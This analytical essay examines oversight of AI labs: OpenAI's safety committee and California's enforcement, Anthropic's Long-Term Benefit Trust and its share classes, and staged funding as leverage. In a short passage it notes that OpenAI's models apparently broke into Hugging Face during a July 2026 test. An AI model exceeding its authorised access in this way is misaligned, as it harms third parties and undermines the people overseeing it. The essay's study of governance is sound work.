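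State oversight matters most when the nonprofit's directors fail to act. The directors owe legal duties to the mission, and Not For Private Gain argues that the attorneys general could step in if the committee allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that these duties partly make up for the overlapping boards. Directors tempted to go along with Altman have to consider that Bonta or Jennings might later ask them to explain the decision.

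Only the state can enforce promises made to it, such as those of an annual public report, a second director who sits only on the nonprofit's board, and regular meetings with Bonta's office. Senior company managers must be available for the meetings every quarter, and members of the nonprofit's board twice a year. The meetings could give the state an early warning, but nothing from them is public.

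### The committee's record

Zico Kolter testified that the committee formally requested two delays, caused others by asking for data and met no pushback. This is still the best public evidence that the committee's power affects what OpenAI does, but his published remarks don't identify the models, the risks or the length of the delays. The two requests would show real strength if the committee held back a finished model for two months over a serious danger, but very little if each delay lasted a few days and was for paperwork that the company was about to complete anyway.

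The timing of the committee's formal requests also matters. The committee's authority dates from a board decision in September 2024, so the requests may have come before the attorneys general secured any commitments. If so, they would show that the committee already worked, and perhaps that OpenAI gave up little by writing the committee's powers into an agreement. If the requests came later, the agreement may have made the committee bolder or the company more willing to wait.

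In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) listed reasons to doubt that the committee can do its job: its members were part-time, it appeared to have no staff, and the nonprofit had no chief executive. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization". If other directors share that view, they may not think oversight needs a budget.

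The committee may have help that hasn't been made public. It can hire advisers privately, and company staff can prepare papers for it. But papers from company staff wouldn't solve the problem Aghion and Tirole described, in which the person with the facts ends up making the decision.

### What the committee knew in July 2026

According to the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that the California Attorney General's Office filed in November 2026, OpenAI claims it learned of its models' break-in at Hugging Face only when Hugging Face reported it. If that claim is true, the committee could hardly have known about the attack sooner, though it might have heard about the earlier warning signs.

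The memorandum may not have entitled the committee to hear about serious test failures. Kolter has the right to any safety information that goes to the company's board, but if staff don't tell the board about a problem, this clause doesn't entitle him to hear about it. A duty to report serious test failures directly to the committee would close that gap, and the unpublished contract may contain one.

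The committee's best-known power was also of little use here, because the company had not released the models. The memorandum covers model development as well as deployment, so the committee may have had the right to stop the tests. That depends on what counts as a safety action under the same unpublished contract. An overseer who sees a model only at the final review before launch will miss dangers that arise during development.

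OpenAI said afterwards that the committee would oversee its investigation. In August it announced new safeguards, slower training and an update to its Preparedness Framework. These were substantial steps, but OpenAI did not make clear whether the committee had demanded them or managers had chosen them.

Soon after, OpenAI released Astra, a model it had rated as having critical hacking ability. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reported that the committee has the final say on such releases and that Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents. The committee presumably allowed the launch. It may have had good evidence that the new safeguards worked, but without knowing its reasons, outsiders can't tell whether the approval was careful or routine.

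### New directors, and a report that is due

OpenAI met one of its deadlines about six weeks early when Paul Christiano became the second nonprofit-only director in September 2026. The OpenAI Foundation credited the attorneys general with helping to strengthen its governance, but the *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment the "bare minimum" because the other nine directors still sit on both boards.

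Christiano may change the committee more than one would expect from the numbers. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at about 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He also asked the world to judge AI developers by behaviour that outsiders can verify.

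Because he has said this in public, he would find it awkward to approve a release he thought dangerous, and his resignation would alarm many people. He can therefore make the kind of threat Schelling described, though he can resign only once. Like Kolter, he is a part-time director. He kept a post at the US government's centre for AI standards, where he has to stay out of matters involving OpenAI and all model evaluations.

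Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that the two directors who joined in July are David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY. Not For Private Gain points out that both companies are significant OpenAI customers, which could create conflicts of interest. The directors' experience in finance will help OpenAI sell shares to the public, but it won't help them assess a model's dangers.

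OpenAI also owes the public an annual report on its progress towards its mission. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have published it by early December. Not For Private Gain had asked for the report to cover when the committee delayed releases, what staff the committee has and how it learned of security incidents. The memorandum requires none of these details, so OpenAI could comply with a promotional account of its charitable grants.

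The committee may get more useful information from outside assessors. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research groups, including METR and Apollo Research, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. If these groups reported directly to the committee, they could supply much of the expertise it seems to lack.

### Whether approval ends the leverage

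Before October 2025, Bonta and Jennings could delay OpenAI's plans by not finishing their reviews. Once they agreed not to object, they could no longer do so. OpenAI had issued the new shares and could collect money from its investors. The memorandum makes California's consent conditional on OpenAI having supplied accurate and complete information, so Bonta could in theory reopen the matter. But unwinding the restructuring would harm thousands of employees and shareholders, as well as the nonprofit, whose stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, so a threat to do it would be hard to believe except after a serious fraud.

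Suing to enforce a single promise is more plausible, especially if the promise is precise. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that compliance with a promise is worth 20 to the state and a lawsuit costs 10. The state should sue only if its chance of winning is above 50%. If OpenAI had missed the deadline for a second director, that chance might have been 90%. If the state complained that the nonprofit had fewer staff than it "reasonably requires", the chance might be 25%, and OpenAI could safely ignore the threat. This fits the record so far. OpenAI appointed the director on time, while the committee's staffing remains in doubt. The late report fits less well because the duty to publish is clear, though a short delay may not be worth a lawsuit.

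California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the July incident. Bonta accused the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state is seeking an injunction and civil penalties. OpenAI had already shown remorse, promised reforms and appointed Christiano, so the lawsuit is strong evidence that approving the restructuring did not make Bonta reluctant to confront the company.

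The lawsuit is weaker evidence about the memorandum, because California sued under its laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which apply even to companies that have never made a deal with the state. The memorandum preserved the state's right to bring such cases but did not create it. The lawsuit also came four months after the harm, whereas the committee is meant to prevent harm.

California named the nonprofit as a defendant along with the company. This could make the nonprofit's directors more demanding, because they now know the state may hold the overseer responsible too. It could also make them less demanding, because lawyers for two defendants in the same case usually want them to agree, and the state might use any doubts the committee recorded about the company's safety work as evidence.

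OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, perhaps in 2027, may restore some of the leverage the states had during the restructuring. Investors will want to know how the lawsuit might end, and OpenAI will again lose money by waiting. Attorneys general from ten states have already asked the federal securities regulator to examine Altman's business dealings before any sale, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*.

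However, OpenAI would not have to give California 21 days' notice of a share sale unless the sale also involved an event that requires notice, such as weakening the rights of the nonprofit's Class N shares. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that those rights, and the committee's contract with the company, will remain in force after the sale. The nonprofit's directors could insist on this themselves, since the company needs their written approval to weaken the Class N rights or to create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. Nine of the 11 directors also sit on the company board they would be negotiating with.

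## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust before and after the 2026 share sale

In October 2026, the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust did not sit on the company's board, whereas most of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors also sat on the board of OpenAI's company. The trustees choose most of Anthropic's directors and can remove them, so they could confront the leadership without voting against themselves. But they can act only through the directors they choose. Anthropic's founders and staff also gained new votes when the company sold shares to the public in November 2026.

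### The 2023 design

Morley, Berger and Simmerman helped design the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers and explained it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful and that the law did not yet constrain the companies building it. They also thought Anthropic could lead on safety only if it succeeded commercially. They therefore wanted a structure that committed the company to safety but still let investors profit.

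Anthropic gave its Class T shares to five trustees. At first, these shares let the trustees elect one of the company's five directors. The number was to rise to two and then three as time passed or Anthropic reached certain fundraising targets. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted the trustees to have no financial interest in Anthropic. A trustee with a financial stake might lose a lot of money by delaying a release.

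Anthropic picked the first trustees, and the trustees have since elected their own successors. They serve one-year terms so that they regularly reassess one another. They must also consider the views of the company's directors and chief executive before appointing anyone. These rules may discourage confrontation, because a trustee who wants to fight the leadership needs colleagues who will vote to keep them for another year.

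The trustees can request any information or resources they reasonably need. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense. This right could give the trustees more of what Aghion and Tirole call real authority, but the trustees still have to know what to ask for. Anthropic must also warn them before it takes certain major steps. The charter's examples include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares, but not releasing a new model to customers.

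The 2023 design allowed three ways of changing the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders or, until the trustees could elect most of the board, with the directors. A large enough majority of stockholders could also make a change without the trustees' consent, which Morley and colleagues call "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. The majority needed was to grow over time, as Anthropic learned from experience and its technology became more powerful.

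The company and some long-standing groups of stockholders can also enforce the trust agreement. This probably allows them to sue trustees who break the trust's rules, but not trustees whose judgment they dislike.

### A majority that lasted less than six weeks

The trust took almost three years to gain a majority of the board. Under an earlier charter, its last seat was due eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, or in May 2027 at the latest. Anthropic had raised more than twice that by November 2024, so the trust may have been entitled to a majority long before it gained one.

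By early 2026, the trust could fill four of the board's seven seats. Its appointees included Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent. loops infers that the trust also chose Chris Liddell, a former White House official, because other groups had filled the remaining seats. On 14 April, Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). With his appointment, the trust had chosen four of the seven directors.

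Kreps resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, and the trust again had only three trustees. It had not replaced him by early October, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares.

The trustees have been slow to fill their own seats too. Paul Christiano, who joined the OpenAI nonprofit's board in 2026, was one of Anthropic's first trustees. He left in April 2024, and the trust took many months to replace him. In August 2026, another trustee, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that Stubbs's appointment in October still left one of the five seats vacant.

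Cuéllar's move from the trust to Anthropic shows a limit to the trustees' financial independence. Trustees have no stake in the company while they serve, but one who hopes for a senior job there afterwards has a reason to stay on good terms with its leaders. Nothing suggests that this influenced Cuéllar. Requiring trustees to wait two years before joining the company would remove doubt about their motives.

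The other trustees in October were Bernanke, the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its members may well be good at choosing directors and noticing when an organisation is hiding something, but they would need others to judge whether a test of a model's hacking skills was sound. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised Stubbs for following evidence "even when it went against the prevailing wisdom", which would be useful if Stubbs had to disagree with her.

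### Five classes of shares

In September 2026, Anthropic asked its shareholders to give its seven co-founders collective control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The founders could not have kept control with ordinary shares. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company.

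Anthropic described the resulting structure in its October prospectus. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) described the same division of powers after trading began on 19 November.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total on general matters |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires |
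| T | The trust | Elects and removes most directors |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |

The founders' 50.1% doesn't apply to the trust's directors. The trust fills four board seats and the founders in effect fill the other three, so public shareholders choose no directors.

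The founders decide how their Class F votes are cast only if most of them agree. Otherwise, those votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, as Lichtenberg explains. Disagreement among the founders would therefore give public investors a say they normally lack. The founders' special share expires once their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the trust could eventually become the most powerful force in the company.

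According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board's directors would also be divided at that point into three groups serving three-year terms. Companies once commonly used this arrangement to slow down hostile takeovers. If the Class T share passed to someone who did not support Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

Founders and trustees also share influence within the board. Nasdaq normally requires an independent nominating committee, which proposes candidates for the board. Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of the seats, and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the committee. In October, the safety and risk committee consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust chose Narasimhan and, according to loops, also chose Liddell.

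If staff and the founders can together overrule the trust, as Mowshowitz concludes, staff votes could strengthen the founders. How much would depend on which of the trust's decisions staff can vote on, how large a majority they need and who can call a vote. If the nominating committee can refer a decision to staff, Daniela Amodei's seat on it would give the founders some influence over when it does so.

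It is also unclear who would make the final decision on a dangerous release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes the trust as opaque and able to stop company decisions. But Popular AI notes that, according to the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Both can be true if the trust stops decisions by changing the people who make them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, said in Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) that he had seen no explicit rule giving the board the last word on such a release. A Delaware board can normally instruct its managers without one, but an explicit rule would leave less room for argument in a crisis.

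### How many votes it takes to overrule the trust

Press reports say that shareholders with 85% of the voting power can change or abolish the trust without its consent. loops read the charter in force in early October 2026 and found no such override. Under that charter, the trust's share could become ordinary stock only if the trust and large majorities of several classes of shareholders agreed. loops therefore presumes that any override is in the unpublished trust agreement.

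Both accounts could be right, since the 85% rule may come from the agreement. The charter may also have changed, and loops expected Anthropic to amend it again just before the share sale to create the founders' special votes.

If the founders' votes count towards the 85% needed to overrule the trust, the founders could block the move by voting together against it, because they hold 50.1% of the votes. If they all voted in favour, they would need another 34.9 percentage points from Class A shareholders, who hold 49.9%. That is about 70% of the Class A votes. If the founders could not agree, their votes would follow those of the other shareholders, and 85% of the Class A votes would have to be in favour.

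On this reading, the share sale protected the trust from investors but made it more dependent on the founders. Before the sale, a large enough group of investors might have overruled the trust despite the founders' objections. Now they would need the founders' help. This helps the trust resist pressure for short-term profit, but it is less helpful if the founders themselves want to release a model the trustees consider dangerous.

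If the founders' votes don't count, investors have more power, because the founders could no longer use the special share to block them. Investors would need 85% of the Class A votes, and the founders would still have their ordinary shares, about 240 million each.

Other unpublished terms could also matter. The charter refers to a voting agreement that appears to include the trust, and loops notes that the agreement might oblige the trust to appoint directors in certain ways. An earlier charter required three-quarters of the directors to approve changes to the trust's rights. If a similar rule applied to the current seven-member board, six directors would have to agree, so any two of the trust's directors could block a change.

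### A dispute over a release

There is no public record of the trust replacing directors to stop a release. The following dispute is hypothetical, and its payoffs are illustrative.

Suppose Anthropic's leaders want to release a model with dangerous hacking skills and the trustees want three more months of tests. The trustees first have to agree among themselves, and with only four in office, they could split two against two.

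The trustees would probably speak to the leaders next, since the 2023 design requires them to consult the company on certain key matters. This gives the leaders a last chance to make an offer, as in the model of face-to-face bargaining. The leaders might propose a month of tests and a release to a few customers. The trustees should accept if they don't expect to get more by fighting.

If the talks fail, the trustees can ask their four directors to stop the release. If all four agree, the trustees win the vote four to three. But the directors owe their duties to the company and may see the evidence differently from the trustees. If each director has an independent 90% chance of supporting the trustees, the chance that all four do is 66%. The trustees can replace a director who disagrees, but they need a willing successor and may have to explain the change publicly.

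A vacancy makes this much harder, because three trust directors against three others would tie the vote. Under the charter in force before the sale, the chief executive breaks ties if he is a director and has no conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei would decide whether to hold back his own company's model. The trust can avoid this by filling its empty seat, which makes its delay in replacing Kreps hard to defend.

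A vote to dismiss Amodei might end differently, because he would have an obvious conflict of interest. If he could neither vote nor break the tie, the trust's three directors would win three to two. The trustees might then find it easier to dismiss the chief executive than to delay one release. That would be awkward for them, since dismissal is the more extreme and less believable threat.

Once the board had ordered the delay, each group could resist in its own way.

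| Group | How it could resist | What it would risk |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | Resign, seek a staff vote if the rules allow one, or ask shareholders to overrule the trust | Their control of the company, its reputation for safety and the value of their shares |
| Staff | Vote against the trust if the rules allow it, or leave | Their jobs and the value of any shares they have yet to receive |
| Investors | Sell shares, refuse new money or join the founders in overruling the trust | A lower share price and, if the trustees are right, the cost of a disaster |

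Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), which made each founder's 240 million shares worth about $20 billion. A 25% fall in the price would cost each founder about $5 billion on paper. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, so most of that loss would fall on the causes they support. This might make them less tempted to fight over money, but founders who want to give billions to charity may still care a good deal about the share price.

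OpenAI's employees expected to lose a share sale in 2023 if Altman did not return. Anthropic's shares already trade on Nasdaq, so no single buyer could cancel its employees' chance to sell because the chief executive had left. But if the share price fell, employees would see every day how much the dispute was costing them. Some might also side with the trustees because they joined Anthropic for its stated concern for safety. The trustees would be more likely to keep their support if they explained their reasons at once, which OpenAI's directors failed to do.

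Investors who dislike the trust's decision to replace directors can easily sell their shares, but selling doesn't bring the old directors back. Amazon and Google have no votes to use against the trust. Their influence depends more on what they supply to Anthropic than on the shares they own.

The trustees risk no money of their own, which makes them hard to buy off but also means they don't share the losses if they are wrong. They could, however, lose the trust's power. If a dispute over one release provoked the founders and shareholders into abolishing the trust, the trustees could not stop later releases.

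### How long the trust could hold out

An override takes time, which gives the trustees some freedom even if they would lose a final vote. Suppose each week of delay costs the founders and investors 1 unit. Overruling the trust takes eight weeks and costs another 10 units in legal fees, lost staff and damage to Anthropic's reputation. If the trustees want a delay of W weeks, an override saves W − 8 weeks. It is worth the trouble only if

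W − 8 > 10,

or if the delay is longer than 18 weeks. The trustees could insist on their three months of tests, about 13 weeks, without giving the other side a good reason to overrule them.

If the founders could win a staff vote within two weeks at the same cost, the limit would fall to 12 weeks and the three-month delay would no longer be safe from an override. If a rival was about to launch and each week of delay cost 2 units, even an eight-week override would be worthwhile for any delay longer than 13 weeks. A power to overrule the trust can therefore limit what the trustees ask for even if nobody uses it.

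The override works like an outside option for the founders and investors, so it does not affect small requests. It matters when they would rather abolish the trust than accept what the trustees want. Those may also be the cases in which the danger is greatest, such as when the trustees think Anthropic should never release a particular model.

### Too weak, or weak enough to attract money

Zach Stein-Perlman, who studies AI companies' safety commitments, argued in *Maybe Anthropic’s Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust under terms Anthropic had not published. Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked. Mowshowitz makes a similar complaint about the 2026 structure, but about founders and employees rather than stockholders.

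Their criticism is strongest when the trust's opponents are united. An 85% threshold would seriously hinder divided shareholders, but it would be less of an obstacle if the founders began with 50.1% and most large investors wanted the same thing. The secrecy is also a problem, because if employees and outsiders don't know what the trustees can do, they can't tell whether the trustees fail to act because they agree or because they are weak.

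Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, has written with Reiter about "mission guardians", people with the power to protect a company's mission from its owners. Fried, however, argues that letting investors overrule the guardians makes such a structure possible to finance. He told Fortune (2026) that the independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker, "could do whatever they wanted", however much it hurt the parent company, Unilever. He called that arrangement ill-considered and had assumed nobody would copy it until OpenAI adopted something similar.

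Investors might care because the trustees' power could make Anthropic's shares worth less. If investors see a 10% chance that the trustees will one day destroy half of Anthropic's value, they should pay 5% less for its shares, or $75 billion less for a company otherwise worth $1.5 trillion. If an override cut the chance to 2%, the discount would fall to $15 billion. Anthropic could then raise more money for the same number of shares, and the trustees would keep their power over ordinary decisions.

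OpenAI's history both weakens and supports Fried's argument. Microsoft invested without being able to vote out the directors, so investors don't always require a formal override. But in November 2023, staff and Microsoft in effect overruled OpenAI's board by preparing to move the company's work elsewhere. A formal override with a high threshold might have been less destructive, because investors would have had a lawful way to appeal and the directors would have known how much support they needed.

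Anthropic's sale is also mixed evidence. The shares sold for more than the $70 to $78 the company had first proposed, according to Vonk, although buyers received almost no control over the company. An override of the trust may have reassured them, or they may simply have relied on the founders to look after the share price. If they were relying on the founders, Anthropic could perhaps have given the trust stronger protection without losing many investors.

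Anthropic defends the trust's limited power by arguing that nobody has tried such an arrangement before. Morley and colleagues write that the company saw the trust as "a kind of modest experiment". Its power would start small, and the majority needed to overrule it would rise as people learned how well it worked. This is a sensible way to test an overseer that might be careless or captured by an outside interest. Frazier called the choice of five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and even a well-chosen group can misjudge a technology it doesn't fully understand.

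But a gradual experiment needs results that people can examine. The trustees publish no account of the advice they give, so outsiders can't tell whether the trustees have earned more power. Their power also didn't simply grow with Anthropic's technology, as the 2023 plan suggested it would. By 2026 they had more seats on the board, but the founders had a new block of votes that might help to overrule them.

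### Signs of quiet influence

The trustees may have more influence than their public record suggests. Kahn reports that they advise the leadership on major decisions, especially those about AI's risks and effects on society.

The best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected organisations in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. The trustees reportedly supported the limited release, which fits the idea that they influence decisions in private but doesn't show that they changed this one. According to Vonk, Anthropic's founders cite the limited release in their letter to investors as an example of their own willingness to move slowly. If the leaders had already chosen it, the trustees only had to agree.

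Better evidence would be a case where the leaders planned a wider release but narrowed it after the trustees objected. Minutes, or testimony like Kolter's about OpenAI's safety committee, could show that this happened without revealing technical secrets.

The trust's influence is easier to see in its appointments. It chose Narasimhan, which put someone with long experience in a heavily regulated industry on the board's safety and risk committee. He may ask for evidence that a technology executive would not think to request. If so, the trust's influence depends less on whether the trustees will start a public dispute than on whether the directors they appoint ask difficult questions at ordinary meetings.

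In February 2026, the trust did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause development unilaterally. The trustees may have agreed with the leadership that the pledge had become unwise, or they may have objected in private and lost, which would suggest that their influence has limits.

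## Money released in stages

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors, but they have no money to withhold. A funder who pays in instalments can withhold the next one if the company takes a direction the funder dislikes. Venture capitalists use staged funding to control startups. A funder who wants an AI lab to take more care could use it too, though it would work less well if the lab could easily raise the money elsewhere.

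### An option to stop

Suppose a startup needs $10 million now and $40 million in a year. By then, everyone will know whether the finished product would be worth $100 million or only $10 million, and the two are equally likely. An investor who hands over all $50 million at the start can expect $55 million of value, a gain of $5 million. An investor who holds back the $40 million can avoid spending it on a product worth only $10 million, which raises the expected gain to $20 million.

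Investors seem to use this option most when it is hardest to see what a company is doing. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied a random sample of 794 venture-funded firms and found that investors checked on a firm more often if it had few tangible assets, spent heavily on research or had a high market value relative to its book value. Tian (2011), in *The Causes and Consequences of Venture Capital Stage Financing*, found that investors farther from a company split their money into more rounds, with less in each and less time between them. An AI lab also spends heavily on research, and its outside overseers struggle to see what it is doing.

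Staging also protects investors from founders. Once an investor has put in all the money, an indispensable founder may insist on cutting the investor's share. *Staged Financing* (Neher, 1999) shows that a founder can't credibly promise not to do this, so some good projects may go unfunded if they need all the money at the start. When the investor pays in stages, the early rounds create assets that serve as collateral for the later ones.

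But an investor can abuse the power to stop funding. After good news, the startup in the example would gain $60 million from another $40 million of investment. If nobody else will provide the money, the investor can demand most of that gain, which economists call a hold-up. Fluck, Garrison and Myers (2005), in *Venture Capital Contracting and Syndication*, simulated such deals and found that founders who expect a hold-up put in less effort. The loss was often so large that the investor would have earned more by paying everything at the start. If other investors competed to fund the later stage, founders worked harder and the first investor also earned more, despite owning a smaller share.

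Contracts can limit hold-ups by fixing milestones in advance, such as a working prototype, and requiring the investor to pay if the company reaches them. Bienz and Hirsch (2005), in *The Dynamics of Venture Capital Contracts*, studied 464 funding rounds at 290 German firms. The parties relied more on fixed milestones when they expected the founder to be in a weak bargaining position later, as long as the work was predictable enough to specify them. But a funder who agrees to pay whenever a lab passes three named safety tests can't withhold the money over a danger that those tests don't cover.

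Milestones also tempt founders to make short-term performance look better so that the investor doesn't abandon the project. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) analyzes this problem and proposes letting the investor convert the investment into a large share of the company. Better-looking results make conversion more likely, so founders who exaggerate their results may lose much of their ownership.

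### What it costs to replace a funder

Fluck and colleagues found that competition among later funders weakens the first investor's power to dictate terms. Bienz and Hirsch report a related result by the economist Jochen Bigus, that hold-ups are less of a problem when a founder would lose little by having to find a new investor. These results suggest that a funder's leverage over an AI lab depends much more on how much the lab would lose by having to replace the money than on the amount provided.

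If a lab can replace a $10 billion instalment with another funder's money that costs it 5% more, the threat to withhold the instalment is worth at most $500 million. The lab might agree to safety tests that cost it $400 million, but if the tests cost $600 million, it should turn to the other funder. Finding new money also takes time, and the cost of the delay adds to the first funder's leverage. The table gives illustrative cases.

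| Instalment | Extra cost of replacing it | Cost of the delay | Most that the threat is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 5%, or $0.5 billion | None | $0.5 billion |
| $10 billion | 5%, or $0.5 billion | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| $1 billion | 50%, or $0.5 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion |

The smallest instalment here gives its funder the most leverage, because the lab would struggle to do without it.

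A funder's reasons for stopping matter too. Fluck and colleagues point out that when an existing investor in a startup refuses to put in more money, other investors usually take it as a bad sign and stay away. They might react differently to a funder who stops over safety concerns. An investor interested mainly in profit might even be attracted to a lab that wants to move faster than its old funder would allow.

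### Musk's donations and Microsoft's investment

Donations funded OpenAI until 2019. Elon Musk gave it about $38 million, including $5 million a quarter in 2016 and 2017, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit against the company. By 2017, the founders had realised they would need far more money. OpenAI (2024) says Musk wanted majority ownership of a new for-profit company, initial control of its board and the job of chief executive, and that he withheld funding during the negotiations.

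On 20 September 2017, Musk made a different demand, emailing the other founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman also said he wanted to keep it. Musk's threat had won him these assurances, but they were easy to give. In November, Brockman wrote privately that he didn't want to commit to keeping OpenAI a nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

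Musk gained nothing lasting by withholding money. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says his representative also asked for two more board seats for him. OpenAI was fighting Musk in court when it published its accounts of his demands, so they may be one-sided. By its account, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman covered salaries and operating costs when Musk stopped paying. Musk left the board in February 2018 but kept paying OpenAI's office rent until 2020.

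Musk's quarterly payments were easy to replace because they were small, but his backing for larger sums was not. In 2015, he told the founders to announce $1 billion in funding and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it received only about $133 million in donations from 2016 to 2020. Emails published by OpenAI (2024) show that Sutskever thought in 2017 that building AGI might take up to $10 billion in hardware. Musk wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

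Microsoft had that much money, but it and other backers wanted a return on it (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into it. In July 2019, Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, more than seven times what OpenAI raised in donations over five years. In exchange, Microsoft received rights to as much as $20 billion of profits, a one-year exclusive licence to sell one of OpenAI's models, and the right to be OpenAI's only cloud supplier.

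OpenAI's leaders had replaced Musk as a funder, but they weakened the nonprofit's mission somewhat by giving investors a claim on the results. Musk's departure probably affected when OpenAI turned to investors more than whether it did. He had never given much more than $20 million a year, so OpenAI would have needed a company like Microsoft even if he had stayed. But when a funder withdraws on principle, the lab may come to depend on a less principled one.

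Musk later tried to enforce his wishes in court. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the judge accepted that a donor could bring such a claim, but the jury took only two hours to find that he had sued too late. A funder who has not yet handed over the money can withhold it without going to court.

### A board seat for $30 million

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, tried to gain influence without threatening to withhold anything. In March 2017, it recommended a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, was to join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance with one other director (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

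The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the money was too little to matter to OpenAI, so OpenAI must have wanted the endorsement of a funder known for its concern about AI risk. An answer to the online question *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* gives a similar account, describing Altman as happy for Open Philanthropy to join but not worried about whether it did.

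The $30 million grant was small compared with the $1 billion OpenAI had announced, but it was more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI actually received from 2016 to 2020. It may therefore have mattered more than people thought at the time. Still, a threat to stop paying would have had little effect if Altman was confident of finding other donors.

The board seat could be worth more than the threat to stop funding, because a director can vote and ask for information even if the company no longer needs the funder's money. According to the same answer, Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but it is hard to say what they would have done without him. A small funder may therefore do better to ask for a lasting right at the start, when its support is most welcome, than to rely on being able to stop funding later.

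### Microsoft's instalments in 2023

By November 2023, Microsoft had paid OpenAI only a fraction of the $13 billion or more it had promised. Kahn (*In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI*, 2023) argued that Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella could threaten to withhold the next payment and the computers OpenAI depended on unless the board reinstated Altman.

OpenAI might have found cash elsewhere. Its revenue was about $80 million a month, and investors had been ready to buy its employees' shares at a high price, although many would have hesitated while the staff were in revolt. It could not have replaced Microsoft's computers quickly, because chips were scarce and tens of millions of customers depended on its models. OpenAI might have had a good legal case against Microsoft for cutting it off, but Kahn pointed out that the damage would come long before a court could help.

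Carrying out the threat would also have hurt Microsoft, because it would have damaged a company in which Microsoft had invested billions. Nadella put pressure on the board in a less destructive way, by offering to hire Altman and the staff. But the directors knew that Microsoft supplied their money and computers, and may have worried about losing them even if nobody mentioned it. Microsoft had no duty to OpenAI's mission, so any leverage it gained from paying in instalments was more likely to hurt the overseers than help them.

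### SoftBank's deadline

OpenAI's next investors tied their funding to a change in its legal structure. Those who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could reportedly ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese investment group SoftBank agreed to lead a round of up to $40 billion, $10 billion of which it planned to raise from other investors. The first $10 billion of the round was due in April and the rest by the end of the year, but the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December.

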